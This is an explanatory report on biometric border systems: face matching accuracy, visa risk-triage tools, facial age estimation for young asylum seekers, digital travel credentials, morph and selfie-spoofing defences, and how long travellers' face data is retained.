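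A traveller who thinks a wrong match caused a problem can contact the CBP Information Center or the department's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program, which handles complaints about screening. Travellers may also be able to get the record through a written request under the Privacy Act or the Freedom of Information Act, although CBP can withhold information that would reveal an investigation. These options help only travellers who know that a face match was the problem. The department says signs and handouts explain the options at selected ports, but admits that some locations have lacked adequate information.

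### How well officers match faces

The department argues that a face algorithm is fairly compared with a human officer, not with perfection, and cites *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* by David White and colleagues (2014). The researchers asked passport officers to compare people standing in front of them with photographs on identity cards. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else and did no better than students. Some officers were very accurate, but neither experience nor training explained why.

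This supports the department's case for using software, but it also shows a weakness in the manual check after a failed match. An officer who accepted 14% of impostors would let through 140 times as many as a system at CBP's 0.1% limit. An impostor might therefore prefer to fail at the gate and be sent to an officer. The real risk should be lower than in the experiment, because the failed match warns the officer, who can also take fingerprints.

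The warning may sway the officer. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), John Howard, Laura Rabbitt and Yevgeniy Sirotin showed volunteers pairs of faces, each labelled with an earlier decision of "same" or "different". The labels did not make people better or worse at telling faces apart, but they shifted ratings of how alike the faces were towards the earlier decision. The effect was the same whether volunteers believed a computer or a person had made that decision. An officer who sees "no match" may therefore need more evidence to accept a genuine traveller, and one who sees "match" may overlook an impostor. However, the volunteers were not trained border officers. The Canadian officers who overruled six in ten referrals were clearly willing to disagree with a machine, though many of those referrals may have had nothing to do with faces.

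Software and people can do better together if they judge separately. The department cites a 2018 study by Jonathon Phillips and colleagues, which found that combining the ratings of a trained forensic examiner and the best algorithm gave more accurate results than combining those of two examiners. The examiners had not seen the algorithm's answer when they gave their ratings. A border agency could copy that arrangement by asking officers to record their own judgement before the screen shows the result, which would add a few seconds per traveller.

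## Software that sorts visa applications or estimates age from a face

A face check tests whether two photographs show the same person. A visa office must also judge whether an applicant is telling the truth, poses a danger or will leave on time. A photograph can't show any of this, but several governments use software to decide which applicants to examine more closely. Other software estimates a person's age from their face.

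### How a confirmed identity feeds the judgement

When the visa office matches Ama to a stored record, officers can see her past refusals, overstays or trips that ended on time, and they treat this history as evidence of what she will do next. The match can help her, because a traveller who has always gone home on time is a lower risk than one with no travel history.

It can also harm her in two ways. A false match can put a stranger's refusal in her file, and nothing alerts the officer or program assessing the risk to the error. A correct match can make an unfair old refusal count against her a second time. Better face recognition reduces false matches but not the harm from unfair refusals.

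### The UK's streaming tool

From 2015 to 2020 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, used a "streaming tool" to sort visa applications by risk. The tool rated each application green, amber or red based on details that included the applicant's nationality. An officer made the final decision, but the rating determined how closely the officer examined the application. The Home Office kept a secret list of nationalities whose applicants automatically got a red rating.

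The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a British charity, challenged the tool in court with help from the legal campaign group Foxglove. They argued that people from listed countries faced more scrutiny, waited longer and were much more likely to be refused. They also said that refusals helped to keep a country on the list, which led to more refusals. The chief inspector of borders had warned in 2017 that the tool might in practice end up making the decisions.

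The Home Office stopped using the tool on 7 August 2020, before a judge ruled on the case. It promised a redesign that would look at unconscious bias and the use of nationality, but did not accept the claimants' allegations. British equality law lets ministers authorise different treatment by nationality in immigration matters, so using nationality was not unlawful in itself. Because the list stayed secret, outsiders could not measure how much of the gap in refusals came from the ratings and how much from real differences between applicants.

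### How past refusals raise future scrutiny

An invented example shows how the loop works. Countries A and B each send 10,000 applicants a year, and in both countries 500 of them do not qualify for a visa. Officers check applications in one of two ways:

- A light check refuses 40% of the unqualified applicants and 1% of the qualified ones, or 200 + 95 = 295 people.
- A close check refuses 80% of the unqualified and, because officers read small doubts as grounds for refusal, 10% of the qualified, or 400 + 950 = 1,350 people.

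Suppose visa software orders close checks on applications from any country whose refusal rate was above 8% in the previous year. In the first year, countries A and B both get light checks, but a fraud ring sends 600 extra applications with forged papers from country A, and officers refuse them all.

| Year | Check on A | Refused from A | Check on B | Refused from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with the fraud ring | Light | 8.4% | Light | 3.0% |
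| 2, ring gone | Close | 13.5% | Light | 3.0% |
| 3 | Close | 13.5% | Light | 3.0% |

From the second year on, the two groups of applicants are identical, but country A's refusal rate never falls back below 8%. Each year 950 of its qualified applicants are refused, compared with 95 from country B. An official who looked only at the refusal rates would conclude that the software had picked the right country.

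The close checks stop 200 more unqualified applicants a year, but the software learns from refusal figures that its own ratings have inflated. An agency could detect this by closely checking a random sample of applicants from every country, which in this example would give a refusal rate of 13.5% for both countries. It could also base the ratings on overstays, which depend less on how suspicious an officer was.

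### Canada's triage of visitor visas

Canada's immigration department has used software to sort visitor visa applications since 2018. It started with online applications from China and India, and in 2022 extended the system to all visitor visa applications from outside Canada. The software applies rules to the details of each application. Some rules come from experienced officers and others from a model trained on past decisions.

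The software sorts applications into tiers. For the most routine files, it approves eligibility, which covers matters such as whether the applicant is likely to leave at the end of their stay. An officer still checks for criminal or security grounds for refusal and makes the final decision. Officers fully assess all other files. The department says the system never refuses anyone or recommends a refusal.

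This design is safer than the British one because the only automatic outcome favours the applicant, but it can still produce unequal results. If officers approved fewer applicants from one country in the past, a model trained on their decisions will put fewer of that country's files in the fast tier. The other files take longer and go to an officer who may know that the software did not classify them as routine.

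There is some reason to worry about those past decisions. In focus groups run for the department by the polling firm Pollara in 2021, employees described colleagues calling certain African countries "the dirty 30". This is evidence about attitudes in the office, but it does not show how the software treats African applicants. Comparing how often each nationality reaches the fast tier, and how often officers who haven't been told the tier agree with it, would test that directly.

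### ETIAS, the EU travel authorisation

Visitors who don't need a visa will soon also have to apply online for permission to visit 30 European countries, through the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS). Which?'s *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos* gives the fee as €20. Most applicants should get an answer within minutes, but it can take up to 14 days if officials want more information and 30 days if they ask for an interview.

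The form asks for personal details, education and occupation, but not a photograph. According to Statewatch's *Europe’s uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS*, software will compare the answers with EU databases, a watchlist and a set of "risk indicators" defined by Frontex, the EU border agency. If nothing matches, the applicant gets the authorisation automatically. Officials in a member state must review any match by hand before approving or refusing the application. Ama needs a visa and will not use ETIAS, but the same kind of indicators will also be used to screen visa applicants.

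A risk indicator is a combination of traits, such as an age range, a nationality, a city of residence and a type of job. The ETIAS regulation of 2018 requires the Commission to derive the underlying risks from several sources, including rates of overstaying and refusal of entry in the EES. The face check at the border makes the record of who overstayed more reliable, and that record affects how the software treats later applicants with similar profiles. Overstay rates are a sounder basis than visa refusals, but the regulation also lists abnormal rates of refused travel authorisations, which could start the same loop as in the example.

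The regulation forbids indicators based solely on sex or age, or on information that reveals race or ethnic origin. Nationality and address can reveal both. Statewatch reports that the board advising Frontex on fundamental rights gave "nationality" and "country and city of residence" as examples of prohibited indicators, because they may stand in for race. The board cited an applicant from Detroit, where about 80% of residents are Black. Yet the regulation lists nationality and residence among the traits an indicator may combine. Frontex can probably comply with both rules only by using narrow combinations and checking which groups they flag.

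The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022, in a case on airline passenger data, that authorities may not use AI to set risk criteria, because people could not effectively challenge criteria that nobody can explain. eu-LISA has nonetheless announced that ETIAS may use AI, though it is unclear for what, and the legal dispute remains open. In a newer case, a Belgian human rights group contests Belgium's broad definition of a security risk, and the court has yet to rule.

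ETIAS has no launch date and has processed no applications, so there are no results to compare by nationality. The Commission had planned to launch it in the last quarter of 2026 but postponed it during the summer because it wants the EES to work reliably first. Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported on 12 August that the delay was indefinite. According to Travel Extra's *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites* (2026), published in October, a start before 2027 is unlikely. Any website now selling an ETIAS is a fraud, and Frontex and a travel trade body have found more than 150 fraudulent or misleading sites.

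### Estimating age from a face

The UK plans to use facial age estimation software to judge whether young asylum seekers without documents are under 18. Like a face recognition algorithm, the software turns a photograph into numbers, but it then estimates the person's age by comparing those numbers with patterns it learned from photographs of people whose ages were known. It does not identify the person or search a gallery of faces.

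Testers usually report the mean absolute error (MAE), which is the average gap between estimated and true age, regardless of whether each estimate is too high or too low. But the direction of the error matters a great deal near 18. In an invented example, three algorithms each estimate the ages of four 17-year-olds.

| Algorithm | Estimates | MAE | Classed as adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15, 15, 15, 15 | 2 years | 0 of 4 |
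| B | 15, 15, 19, 19 | 2 years | 2 of 4 |
| C | 19, 19, 19, 19 | 2 years | 4 of 4 |

All three have the same mean absolute error, but A protects every child and C protects none. An error of two years would hardly matter for a 40-year-old, but it can move a 17-year-old into adult accommodation.

### How accurate the software is

NIST also runs the main public test of age estimation. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues tested six commercial prototypes on about 11 million photographs for *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (2024). On a set of visa photographs that NIST had also used in 2014, the lowest mean absolute error fell from 4.3 years to 3.1. Those photographs came from US consulates in Mexico, so the improvement is weak evidence of accuracy for applicants from Sudan or Eritrea.

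The next table gives the MAE in years for three of the six algorithms on people aged 18 to 24.

| Algorithm | Immigration office photographs | Police mugshots | Border photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incode | 3.0 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Dermalog | 3.3 | 3.8 | 5.1 |
| Neurotechnology | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.4 |

Two of the three do clearly worse on the lower-quality border photographs. NIST found that no algorithm was best throughout. It also reported that error rates were almost always higher for female faces than for male faces.

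Newer algorithms estimate age more accurately. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports lower errors in the May 2026 results, including for East African women and girls with software from Cognitec, the German company that will supply the UK Home Office. Progress has been limited at the ages that matter most, though. The Home Office's *Facial age estimation* (2026), a public guide to its plans, puts the error of even the top systems at around 2.5 years between ages 16 and 18.

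Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom in the Netherlands, extracted the data behind NIST's charts for the algorithm Cognitec submitted in April 2026. The algorithm classified more than a third of 16-year-olds as adults in good photographs from immigration offices, and more than two-thirds in border photographs. Across NIST's collections, it estimated that more than half of 16-year-old West Africans were over 18, compared with fewer than a quarter of Eastern Europeans of the same age. Europeans made up less than 2% of the asylum seekers whose age the UK assessed in 2025.

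### The 4.6-year error

Lighthouse Reports also obtained an internal Home Office evaluation dated April 2025. Officials had run seven algorithms on 2.5 million images, mostly visa and residence permit photographs. The evaluation mainly covers the best performer, which is unnamed and may or may not be Cognitec's. That algorithm tended to overestimate the age of minors, and its average estimate for 17-year-olds was above 18. For girls under 18 from sub-Saharan Africa, the average error was 4.6 years.

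Lighthouse concludes that the software could take a 14-year-old girl for an adult, since adding the average error of 4.6 years gives 18.6. This could happen, but it is not a typical result, because 4.6 is the average of absolute errors over all girls under 18 in the group, and the software may have judged some of them too young. The evaluation is also more than a year and a half old, and the Home Office has not published it.

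In another respect, 4.6 years may be too optimistic, because most of the test images were better than the photographs officers take when someone has just come off a small boat. The evaluation had such photographs of only about 500 people, and described them as "routinely worse" than later ones of the same people. Officials could not tell whether poor estimates came from the picture quality or from the effects of trauma and the journey on people's faces.

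### Would a safety margin help?

Shops that use this software to check for buyers under 18 often ask for proof of age from anyone who looks under 25. This higher cut-off is called a challenge age. The figures below show its effect, assuming that errors follow a bell curve and are as often too high as too low. The last column uses an MAE of 2.5 years.

| Cut-off | 16-year-olds classed as adults, MAE 2.5 | 16-year-olds classed as adults, MAE 4.6 | 22-year-olds classed as children |
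|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 26% | 36% | 10% |
| 21 | 6% | 19% | 37% |
| 25 | 0.2% | 6% | 83% |

Raising the cut-off protects far more children in both groups, but it also treats most young adults as children and widens the relative gap between the groups. At a cut-off of 18, a child in the second group is 1.4 times as likely to be classed as an adult as one in the first, and at 25 about 29 times as likely. Lighthouse Reports found the same pattern in Cognitec's real results. West African 16-year-olds were more than twice as likely as Eastern European ones to be classed as adults at a cut-off of 18, and more than ten times as likely at 24.

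The ratio is a poor reason to reject a higher cut-off, since raising the cut-off makes every group of children safer. The Home Office says the software can allow a margin of error like the one its officers apply, but its guide does not give the figure.

### The Home Office's case

Officers already make these decisions by eye, often within hours of an arrival and under time pressure. They treat a person who claims to be a child as an adult only if two officers independently judge that the person's appearance and demeanour very strongly suggest someone "significantly over 18". In other doubtful cases, they treat the person as a child and refer them to a local authority, where social workers make a fuller assessment. The Home Office argues that a software estimate would give officers a repeatable check on their judgement, without the X-rays or scans it once considered. It also points out that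 mistaking an adult for a child is dangerous too, because an adult placed in a children's home or school is a risk to the children there.

The best argument for trying software that estimates age from a face is how often the current method fails. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports 6,400 age cases in the year to March 2026, with 43% initially judged to be adults. Of those judged adult between July and December 2025, 17% later turned out to be children, though Biometric Update gives the same 17% as the share wrongly taken for children, the opposite error. The Helen Bamber Foundation, a charity, found 755 children wrongly classed as adults in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *From phrenology to performance data, UK immigration age estimation debate intensifies*. In a sample that the chief inspector of borders reviewed, local authorities later decided the cases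 of 29 people whom officers had treated as adults, and found that 22 were children.

These figures do not show that the software would do better than officers. Nobody has published a study that compares officers' judgments of the same people with and without a software estimate. There is also reason to expect more errors at the border than in NIST's tests, because officers would use the software only when they doubt someone's age, so the children it assesses will mostly be those who look older than they are. The algorithm also judges by appearance, so it is likely to make the same mistake as the officer, who would take the estimate as confirmation. An age estimate from a photograph is therefore not an independent check, unlike a fingerprint check after a failed face match.

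### The objections

Human Rights Watch's *The UK's Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* (2026) calls on the government to scrap the plan because the government's own tests showed worse results for Africans. Anna Bacciarelli, a researcher at the group, told Lighthouse Reports for *Asylum by Algorithm* that officers tend to trust a computer over their own judgement, so leaving the decision to them offers little reassurance. More than 60 organisations raised concerns in a joint letter to the border security minister in June, as Collings (2026) reports in *EFF Joins 60+ Groups Urging the UK to Halt Face Estimation*.

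The Home Office disbanded its scientific advisory committee on age assessment days before announcing the plans. Tim Cole, a medical statistician who sat on the committee, suspects it did so because the members "would have been quite damning about it".

*Classified Before Heard* (Jha, 2026) raises an objection that would apply even to accurate software. The first age decision comes before a social worker is involved and usually before the young person has a lawyer. It cannot be appealed, only challenged through judicial review, in which a court examines whether the decision was lawful. Someone classed as an adult goes into adult accommodation, may face detention, and loses the right to have a responsible adult present at the asylum interview. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld the two-officer policy, reasoning that people could challenge individual mistakes. A 16-year-old who has just arrived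 is poorly placed to do so, and an official-looking age estimate in the file could make it harder.

Cognitec replies that every algorithm in NIST's test shows demographic differences, that image quality often plays a part, and that its own differences are small compared with those of similarly accurate software. NIST's results support the first two points. Being no worse than its competitors does not make the software good enough for this purpose, and the Home Office has not yet said what error rate would be acceptable.

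### Where the UK project stands

When the Home Office published its May 2026 guide, officers were not using age estimation in real decisions. The department planned to test it throughout 2026 and introduce it at the border in 2027. Biometric Update's *UK selects Cognitec for facial age estimation in asylum assessments* reports that the contract is worth £322,000 over three years from 1 June 2026, with Akhter Computers as the main contractor and Cognitec supplying the algorithm.

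The Home Office has asked the National Physical Laboratory to review the tests independently. Foxglove is also campaigning for the release of the official impact assessments, and its October appeal, *Email Shabana Mahmood* (2026), accuses the home secretary of refusing to publish them. The questions POST lists for Parliament to settle include what level of accuracy is sufficient and whether immigration needs a stricter standard than other uses.

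## Digital travel credentials and enrolment by phone

Governments now want travellers to do part of the passport check on their phones before the journey. An app copies the passport data into a digital travel credential, a signed file that the traveller can send ahead to the border authority. This could shorten the check on arrival, but nobody supervises a selfie taken at home, and a file is easier to copy than a passport.

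### How a phone makes a credential

The rules come from *Guiding Core Principles for the Development of Digital Travel Credential (DTC)* (2025), a policy paper by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets passport standards. Under those rules, enrolment on a phone can run as follows:

1. The phone's camera reads the printed lines at the bottom of the passport's photo page, and the app derives from them the key that unlocks the chip.
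2. The phone reads the holder's details and photograph from the chip, along with a security file. Fingerprints and iris images normally stay on the chip, behind stronger locks.
3. The app checks the issuing state's signature.
4. The holder takes a selfie, and software tests whether a live person is in front of the camera.
5. The app compares the selfie with the chip photograph, one-to-one.
6. If the holder agrees, the app encrypts the credential and sends it ahead.

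The signature check depends on hashes, which are short codes computed from blocks of data. If anything in a block changes, so does its hash. The security file lists a hash for each block on the chip, and the state signed that list when it made the passport. The app recomputes the hashes, compares them with the list, and checks the signature with the state's public key. If a forger had swapped Ama's photograph, the new hash would not match the one on the list, and the forger could not sign a new list without the state's private key.

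An exact copy of the file carries the same valid signature, so the signature does not show who is holding the file. Some passports guard against copying with a secret key that stays inside the chip, so a chip reader can test whether the chip is the original. ICAO leaves this feature optional.

When the app sends the file, ICAO requires it to verify the recipient and encrypt the file for that recipient, so that companies passing the data along cannot read it. Ordinary web encryption is not enough. The recipient must also confirm that the file has arrived.

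Genuine holders can fail at several of these steps. If 98% of them take a usable selfie, 97% of those pass the live-person test and 99% of those match their passport photograph, only 94% finish. The other 6% can go to a desk if the app is voluntary and the desk is staffed.

### ICAO's three types

ICAO divides a digital travel credential into a data file and a physical object that shows the file belongs to the person presenting it. The object can be the passport itself or a device such as a phone.

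| Type | Who makes the credential | What the traveller carries | If the device or reader fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, bound to the passport | Anyone who reads the chip, such as the traveller's app | The passport, without exception | An officer checks the passport |
| 2, bound to a device and the passport | The issuing state | The device, and ICAO says the passport as well | An officer checks the passport |
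| 3, bound to a device only | The issuing state | The device | The traveller has no other document |

ICAO notes in a separate guide that the type numbers are not a ranking. Type 3 would suit a traveller who has lost a passport abroad and needs an emergency document to get home. Type 2 lets the state include a sharper photograph than the one on the chip, which should reduce false non-matches. By October 2025 ICAO had finished the specification for the data file but not for the device, so only Type 1 was ready for use.

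A false non-match matters far more with Type 3 because an officer could not ask the rejected traveller for a passport booklet. If the false non-match rate (FNMR) is 0.2%, a million trips produce 2,000 such rejections. In its risk table, ICAO warns that a person rejected this way could be unable to board or enter a country, and it lists "None" under "mitigation".

A Type 1 credential holds Ama's identity data but no visas or travel history, so if her visa is a sticker, she still has to show the passport page it is on.

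### Why the file alone is not enough

In its paper, ICAO describes the credential as a simple file with no copy protection, and warns that criminals could collect such files and look for one that resembles a client. At the rate NIST measured for the Innovatrics algorithm, a smuggler with 50 stolen passports of young Polish men would have about a 0.3% chance of finding one that matches a similar client. With 10,000 stolen files, the chance would be about 46%.

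The defence is to check at the border both the traveller's face and that the traveller holds the passport or registered device that belongs to the file. ICAO allows an authority to skip one of these checks after assessing the risk, but says this weakens the link between the traveller and the credential.

People report a lost passport but may not think to tell the passport office about a lost phone, and they are even less likely to report buying a new one. ICAO therefore recommends short validity periods for credentials stored on phones. One phone can hold several people's credentials, which suits families, but ICAO asks states to consider how someone could use this to exploit children and other vulnerable people.

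### The EU travel app

The European Commission proposed an "EU Digital Travel" app in October 2024. Governments agreed their negotiating position in November 2025. The following month, members of the European Parliament asked for the app to start 18 months after the law takes effect, instead of in 2030 as the Commission had proposed (European Parliament, *MEPs endorse digital pre-clearance system to speed up EU border crossings*). Parliament and the governments reached a provisional agreement on 1 December 2026 (Council of the EU, *EU agrees on digital travel system to make travel easier*, 2026), which both must still formally adopt.

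The terms of the EU's planned digital travel app follow ICAO's Type 1 credential. According to *EU advances free digital travel app for border checks* (Corry, 2026), the app will be free and voluntary for EU and non-EU citizens aged 16 or over who have a biometric passport. They must still carry the passport. The credential will include the face image but not fingerprints, and authorities will be able to check documents up to 36 hours before arrival. Non-EU travellers will be able to use the app to register in advance for the EES, see how many days of their permitted stay remain, and apply for a digital visa or an ETIAS authorisation.

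*EU agrees on app for voluntary advance travel checks with facial recognition* (Monroy, 2026) reports that the app checks whether the chip is genuine and compares the user's face with the photograph on it. The system deletes the data within 12 hours of the border crossing, or within 24 hours of the planned date if the traveller never arrives.

eu-LISA has four years from the law's entry into force to get the system running, and member states then have two more before they must issue credentials on request. If the law takes effect in early 2027, those deadlines fall in early 2031 and early 2033, although Monroy reports that officials are aiming for 2030. The Commission expects development to cost eu-LISA almost €50 million and each member state a one-off €2 million. A separate app called Travel to Europe already supports EES registration, according to Caribbean News Digital's *La UE acuerda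 desplegar una aplicación de viaje digital gratuita*.

In Bonfiglio's *EU Agrees to Implement New Digital Travel System*, Ireland's justice minister, Jim O'Callaghan, makes the governments' case that the system lets border guards check travellers early, which helps them detect criminals, and makes crossing easier for honest visitors. The security argument is reasonable, because a guard with 36 hours can examine a doubtful document more carefully than one with 90 seconds.

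The time saved depends on how many people enrol and how much work the app removes from the desk. At 90 seconds per EES check, ten desks clear 200 passengers in 30 minutes. If half the passengers use the app and it saves each of them 40 seconds, the time falls to about 23 minutes. Visa-exempt visitors on their first trip will gain less, because the credential contains no fingerprints, so the guard must still take them.

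The nearest thing to a pilot is the Smile project, which the Commission and Frontex ran several years ago. Volunteers sent passport details, fingerprints and a photograph in advance through an app. Those arriving by car stayed in their seats and put their documents into a reader, while cameras captured their faces and number plates. The barrier opened if everything matched the data they had sent. Smile shows that the procedure can work, but its volunteers had prepared for the trial, so it is poor evidence of how long ordinary travellers would queue in August.

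### Walking through without showing a passport

Some systems go further and let travellers pass without taking out a document, as CBP's departure gates already do. Liang (2026), in *SITA launches walk-through biometric border processing system*, describes a lane from SITA, an airline technology company, that combines checks before travel with face matching while people walk. Cárdenas (2026), in *Border capacity is becoming a policy decision*, makes the economic argument that such methods could let an airport handle more passengers without building more halls.

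A lane of this kind has two technical weaknesses. People turn their heads as they walk, which raises both kinds of matching error. And when nobody presents a passport or a phone, the software has no claimed identity to check, so it has to search a gallery. Only the face then links the traveller to a credential, which is the weaker arrangement that ICAO warns about. A cautious airport could use the lane for passengers with high similarity scores and ask the rest for a passport, but an impostor with a high score would still get through.

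### Passport photographs blended from two people

A morph is a photograph that blends two people's faces. If one of them gets a passport with it, the other may be able to travel on the same document. The passport is genuine, so the signature check passes, and a credential made from its chip contains the same morph.

Face recognition is a weak defence against morphs, which are photographs that blend two people's faces. Suppose a morph scores 75 against each person and the threshold is 60, so both pass. A threshold above 75 would stop them, but it would also reject every honest traveller whose old or badly lit photograph scores below it. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, developers are getting better at detecting morphs, but face recognition algorithms are not getting better at resisting them.

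Detectors work in one of two ways. Single-image detectors look for traces of blending in the photograph alone, which suits a passport office. Differential detectors also use a second, genuine photograph, such as one taken at the border. NIST gives these results for the best of them:

| Detector | Morphs detected |
|---|---|
| Single-image, trained on pictures from the software that made the morph | Up to 100%, with 1% of genuine photographs wrongly flagged |
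| Single-image, facing unfamiliar software | Can fall well below 40% |
| Differential | 72% to 90% |

The drop in detection accuracy on morphs made with unfamiliar software matters most, because a passport office does not know which tool a fraudster used. Morphs made with diffusion models, a common type of AI image generator, are the hardest to detect, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*.

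False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose a passport office receives a million applications a year, 100 of them with morphs. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of genuine photographs and catches 40% of morphs would raise about 10,000 alarms, of which 40 would be real. NIST's ongoing test, *FATE MORPH*, uses a stricter false detection rate of 0.3%. At that rate the office would still flag about 3,000 honest applicants, or about 30 for each morph, even if the detector caught every morph.

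Staff therefore need a procedure for the alarms, and NIST (2025) published guidance on what agencies might do after an alarm. Asking officers to look harder won't be enough. Biometric Update reports a study in which explaining morphs to people made only a small difference to how many they spotted.

Preventing morphs when the photo is taken is more reliable than detecting them later. NIST says that trusted photo capture reduces the threat significantly, for instance when an official takes the applicant's picture instead of accepting one they bring or upload. Where that is impossible, NIST judges some detectors accurate enough to be useful. Governments that move passport applications onto phones for convenience may weaken their best protection against morphs.

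### Fake and injected selfies

Someone enrolling with another person's passport has to get past the selfie check. They can show the camera a printed photograph, a screen or a mask, which is called a presentation attack, or bypass the camera and feed a fake picture or video into the app, which is called an injection attack.

In 2023 NIST published its first test of software that detects presentation attacks. The test covered 82 passive algorithms, which judge the picture without asking the user to blink or turn their head. Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* concluded that the best could catch most attempts. According to Biometric Update's *NIST unmasks results of presentation attack detection and image defect software testing*, NIST researcher Mei Ngan said that combining four of the top performers on one test worked better than using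 any of them alone.

If an app rejects a selfie whenever any one of its detectors flags it as fake, it catches more fakes but also rejects more genuine users. For example, if two independent detectors each miss 10% of fakes and wrongly reject 1% of genuine selfies, together they miss only 1% of fakes but reject about 2% of genuine selfies. Combining the detectors' scores into one decision, as NIST did, can give a better balance.

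These results are three years old, and image generators have improved greatly since then. A test of fakes shown to a camera also gives little information about injected ones, which need other defences, such as proof that the picture came from the phone's own camera.

The closest Department of Homeland Security evidence on unequal errors comes from its test of the TSA PreCheck prototype, whose face-detection software failed more often for some groups than for others. A phone selfie depends on the user's own lighting and camera, so there is good reason to expect gaps there too. A government buying a test that checks for a live person should ask what share of genuine users it rejects in each group.

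Under the EU's plan, a fake selfie alone does not get an impostor across the border, because a guard still sees the passport and checks the traveller's face again. The danger is greater where enrolment is the last serious check, as it could be with a Type 3 credential. ICAO therefore suggests that states require people to enrol in person, match their face one-to-one, or tie enrolment to a national digital identity.

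### Where to keep the template

Airports and airlines also use facial recognition to speed passengers through their own checkpoints, and must decide where to store the face templates. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, assessed four storage designs in an opinion on airports. Riehle's *EDPB Opinion on Facial Recognition Technology at Airports* lists the checkpoints covered as security, baggage drop-off, boarding and lounges. The EDPB's opinion does not cover passport control.

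| Where the template is | Who can unlock it | The Board's view |
|---|---|---|
| On the passenger's own device | The passenger | Can comply with EU data protection law |
| In a central database, encrypted | Only the passenger, who holds the key | Can comply |
| On a server at the airport, encrypted | The airport operator | Does not comply |
| In a cloud service, encrypted | The airline or its cloud provider | Does not comply |

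The Board objects to operator-held storage first because a single breach could expose many people's data. If an airport enrols 50,000 passengers a day and keeps their data for 48 hours, the typical period in the Board's airport example, its server holds about 100,000 people's identities and templates. A thief who obtained the data and the operator's key could use them to identify all those people in other places. If each passenger holds their own key, a thief who steals one phone can unlock only that passenger's record.

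The Board also objects that passengers lose control of their data. An operator could gradually extend the system to track people, and an outsider with access could impersonate them (Balajawahar, 2024). Such storage therefore needs a particularly strong justification. The Board did not find one, partly because less intrusive designs can do the same job, according to *EDPB Opinion on Facial Recognition in Airports*, a summary by the law firm Pearl Cohen. Even the two acceptable designs may cover only passengers who actively enrol and consent (Passenger Terminal Today).

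Airports can fairly reply that shorter queues are a real benefit, that 48 hours is a short time, and that walking past a camera is easier than taking out a phone at every checkpoint. The last point is the strongest, because both acceptable designs require the passenger to present something. But that extra step also improves accuracy, because the passenger's key opens one record and the software makes one comparison instead of searching the whole gallery. If comparisons are independent, keeping the false positive identification rate (FPIR) at 0.0003 in a gallery of 100,000 requires a false match rate (FMR) of about 1 in 330 million. An airport could loosen that requirement by searching only one flight at a time, but it would then have to sort passengers by flight.

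The EU travel app mixes these designs. The credential stays on the phone, but the traveller sends a copy to a border authority that can read it. If Ama sends hers 36 hours before she lands and the authority deletes it 12 hours after she crosses the border, the authority holds it for about 48 hours. India's Digi Yatra app for air passengers also keeps the credential on the phone and shares it with the airport before departure.

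### What sharing fewer facts can hide

An airline may need a passenger's name and passport number but not her photograph. ICAO now allows a traveller to send only part of the credential. An earlier draft had ruled out this "selective disclosure" until experts had done more work on it, but the 2025 version added a limited form. The recipient gets some of the data blocks and the security file, which contains the signed hashes needed to check those blocks without seeing the rest.

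Nobody can share only part of a block. The passport's basic data, apart from the photograph, are all in one block, so a company that needs only Ama's name also gets her date of birth, nationality and passport number. A lounge that wants proof she is over 18 learns exactly how old she is. Ama could share single facts only if the state signed each one separately, which existing passport chips do not provide.

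These measures hide little from the border authority. ICAO does not count a file without the photograph as a travel credential, because nobody can use it to establish identity at a border. The guard at Frankfurt needs Ama's details and her face, and uses them to look up her recorded entries and refusals in state databases. She can keep her photograph from the airline, and encryption can keep the whole file from the companies that carry it. If she withholds the file from the border authority, she goes to the ordinary desk, where the guard reads the same data from her passport chip.

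## Where travellers' face data is kept, shared and reused

The border authority gets a photograph of Ama's face whichever desk or gate she uses. Her citizenship and the country she enters determine how long the authority keeps the photograph and who else may search it.

### One photograph in the US system

Suppose Ama later flies to a trade fair in Chicago, sitting next to an American who agrees to the face check. CBP photographs both of them on arrival and sends the pictures to its Traveler Verification Service (TVS). DHS's *Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens Upon Entry* (2025), the rule that extended US face checks to all foreign travellers, governs what happens next.

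| Copy | Where it is | How long CBP allows it to stay |
|---|---|---|
| Picture taken by an airline's camera | The airline or airport | Until the airline has sent it to CBP |
| The American's live picture | TVS | Until CBP confirms citizenship, at most 12 hours |
| Gallery photographs for the flight | TVS, in an outside company's cloud | 12 hours after entry or departure |
| Ama's live picture | CBP's internal cloud | 14 days |
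| Ama's live picture, second copy | IDENT, the department's biometric database | Up to 75 years for some records |

CBP normally deletes the American's picture at once, but it allows up to 12 hours in case the network fails and pictures wait in a queue that nobody can open. A dual national who travels as a foreigner and shows no proof of US nationality is treated like Ama. CBP also sends pictures of Americans in the Global Entry programme to IDENT.

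CBP uses the 14 days to confirm identities, check the algorithm's accuracy and audit the system. DHS says it needs the 75 years for "subjects of interest" in immigration, border and police work, but it also sends IDENT photographs of ordinary visitors. It does not say how long IDENT keeps the photograph of a tourist who broke no rule.

IDENT held the biometrics of more than 250 million people in 2020, according to DHS OIG's *Review of CBP's Major Cybersecurity Incident during a 2019 Biometric Pilot* (2020). DHS shares this data with the Departments of Justice and Defense. Other federal agencies can search it if DHS approves and the purpose fits the public notices that describe each database. DHS writes those notices, so it can widen the permitted uses by publishing a new one. Individual users need a security or suitability clearance and a job that requires the data.

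Airlines may not keep travellers' pictures for their own business, and they must let CBP check that they have deleted them. CBP sends them only "match" or "no match" and a number tied to the booking. By January 2024, CBP had made 14 security and privacy assessments and found no partner keeping photographs. That is more checking than the single airline audit that GAO found in 2020, but the result may not hold for partners that CBP has not assessed.

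### One photograph in the EU system

The EU sets fixed periods for the EES. The European Union's regulation starts the clock when the traveller leaves.

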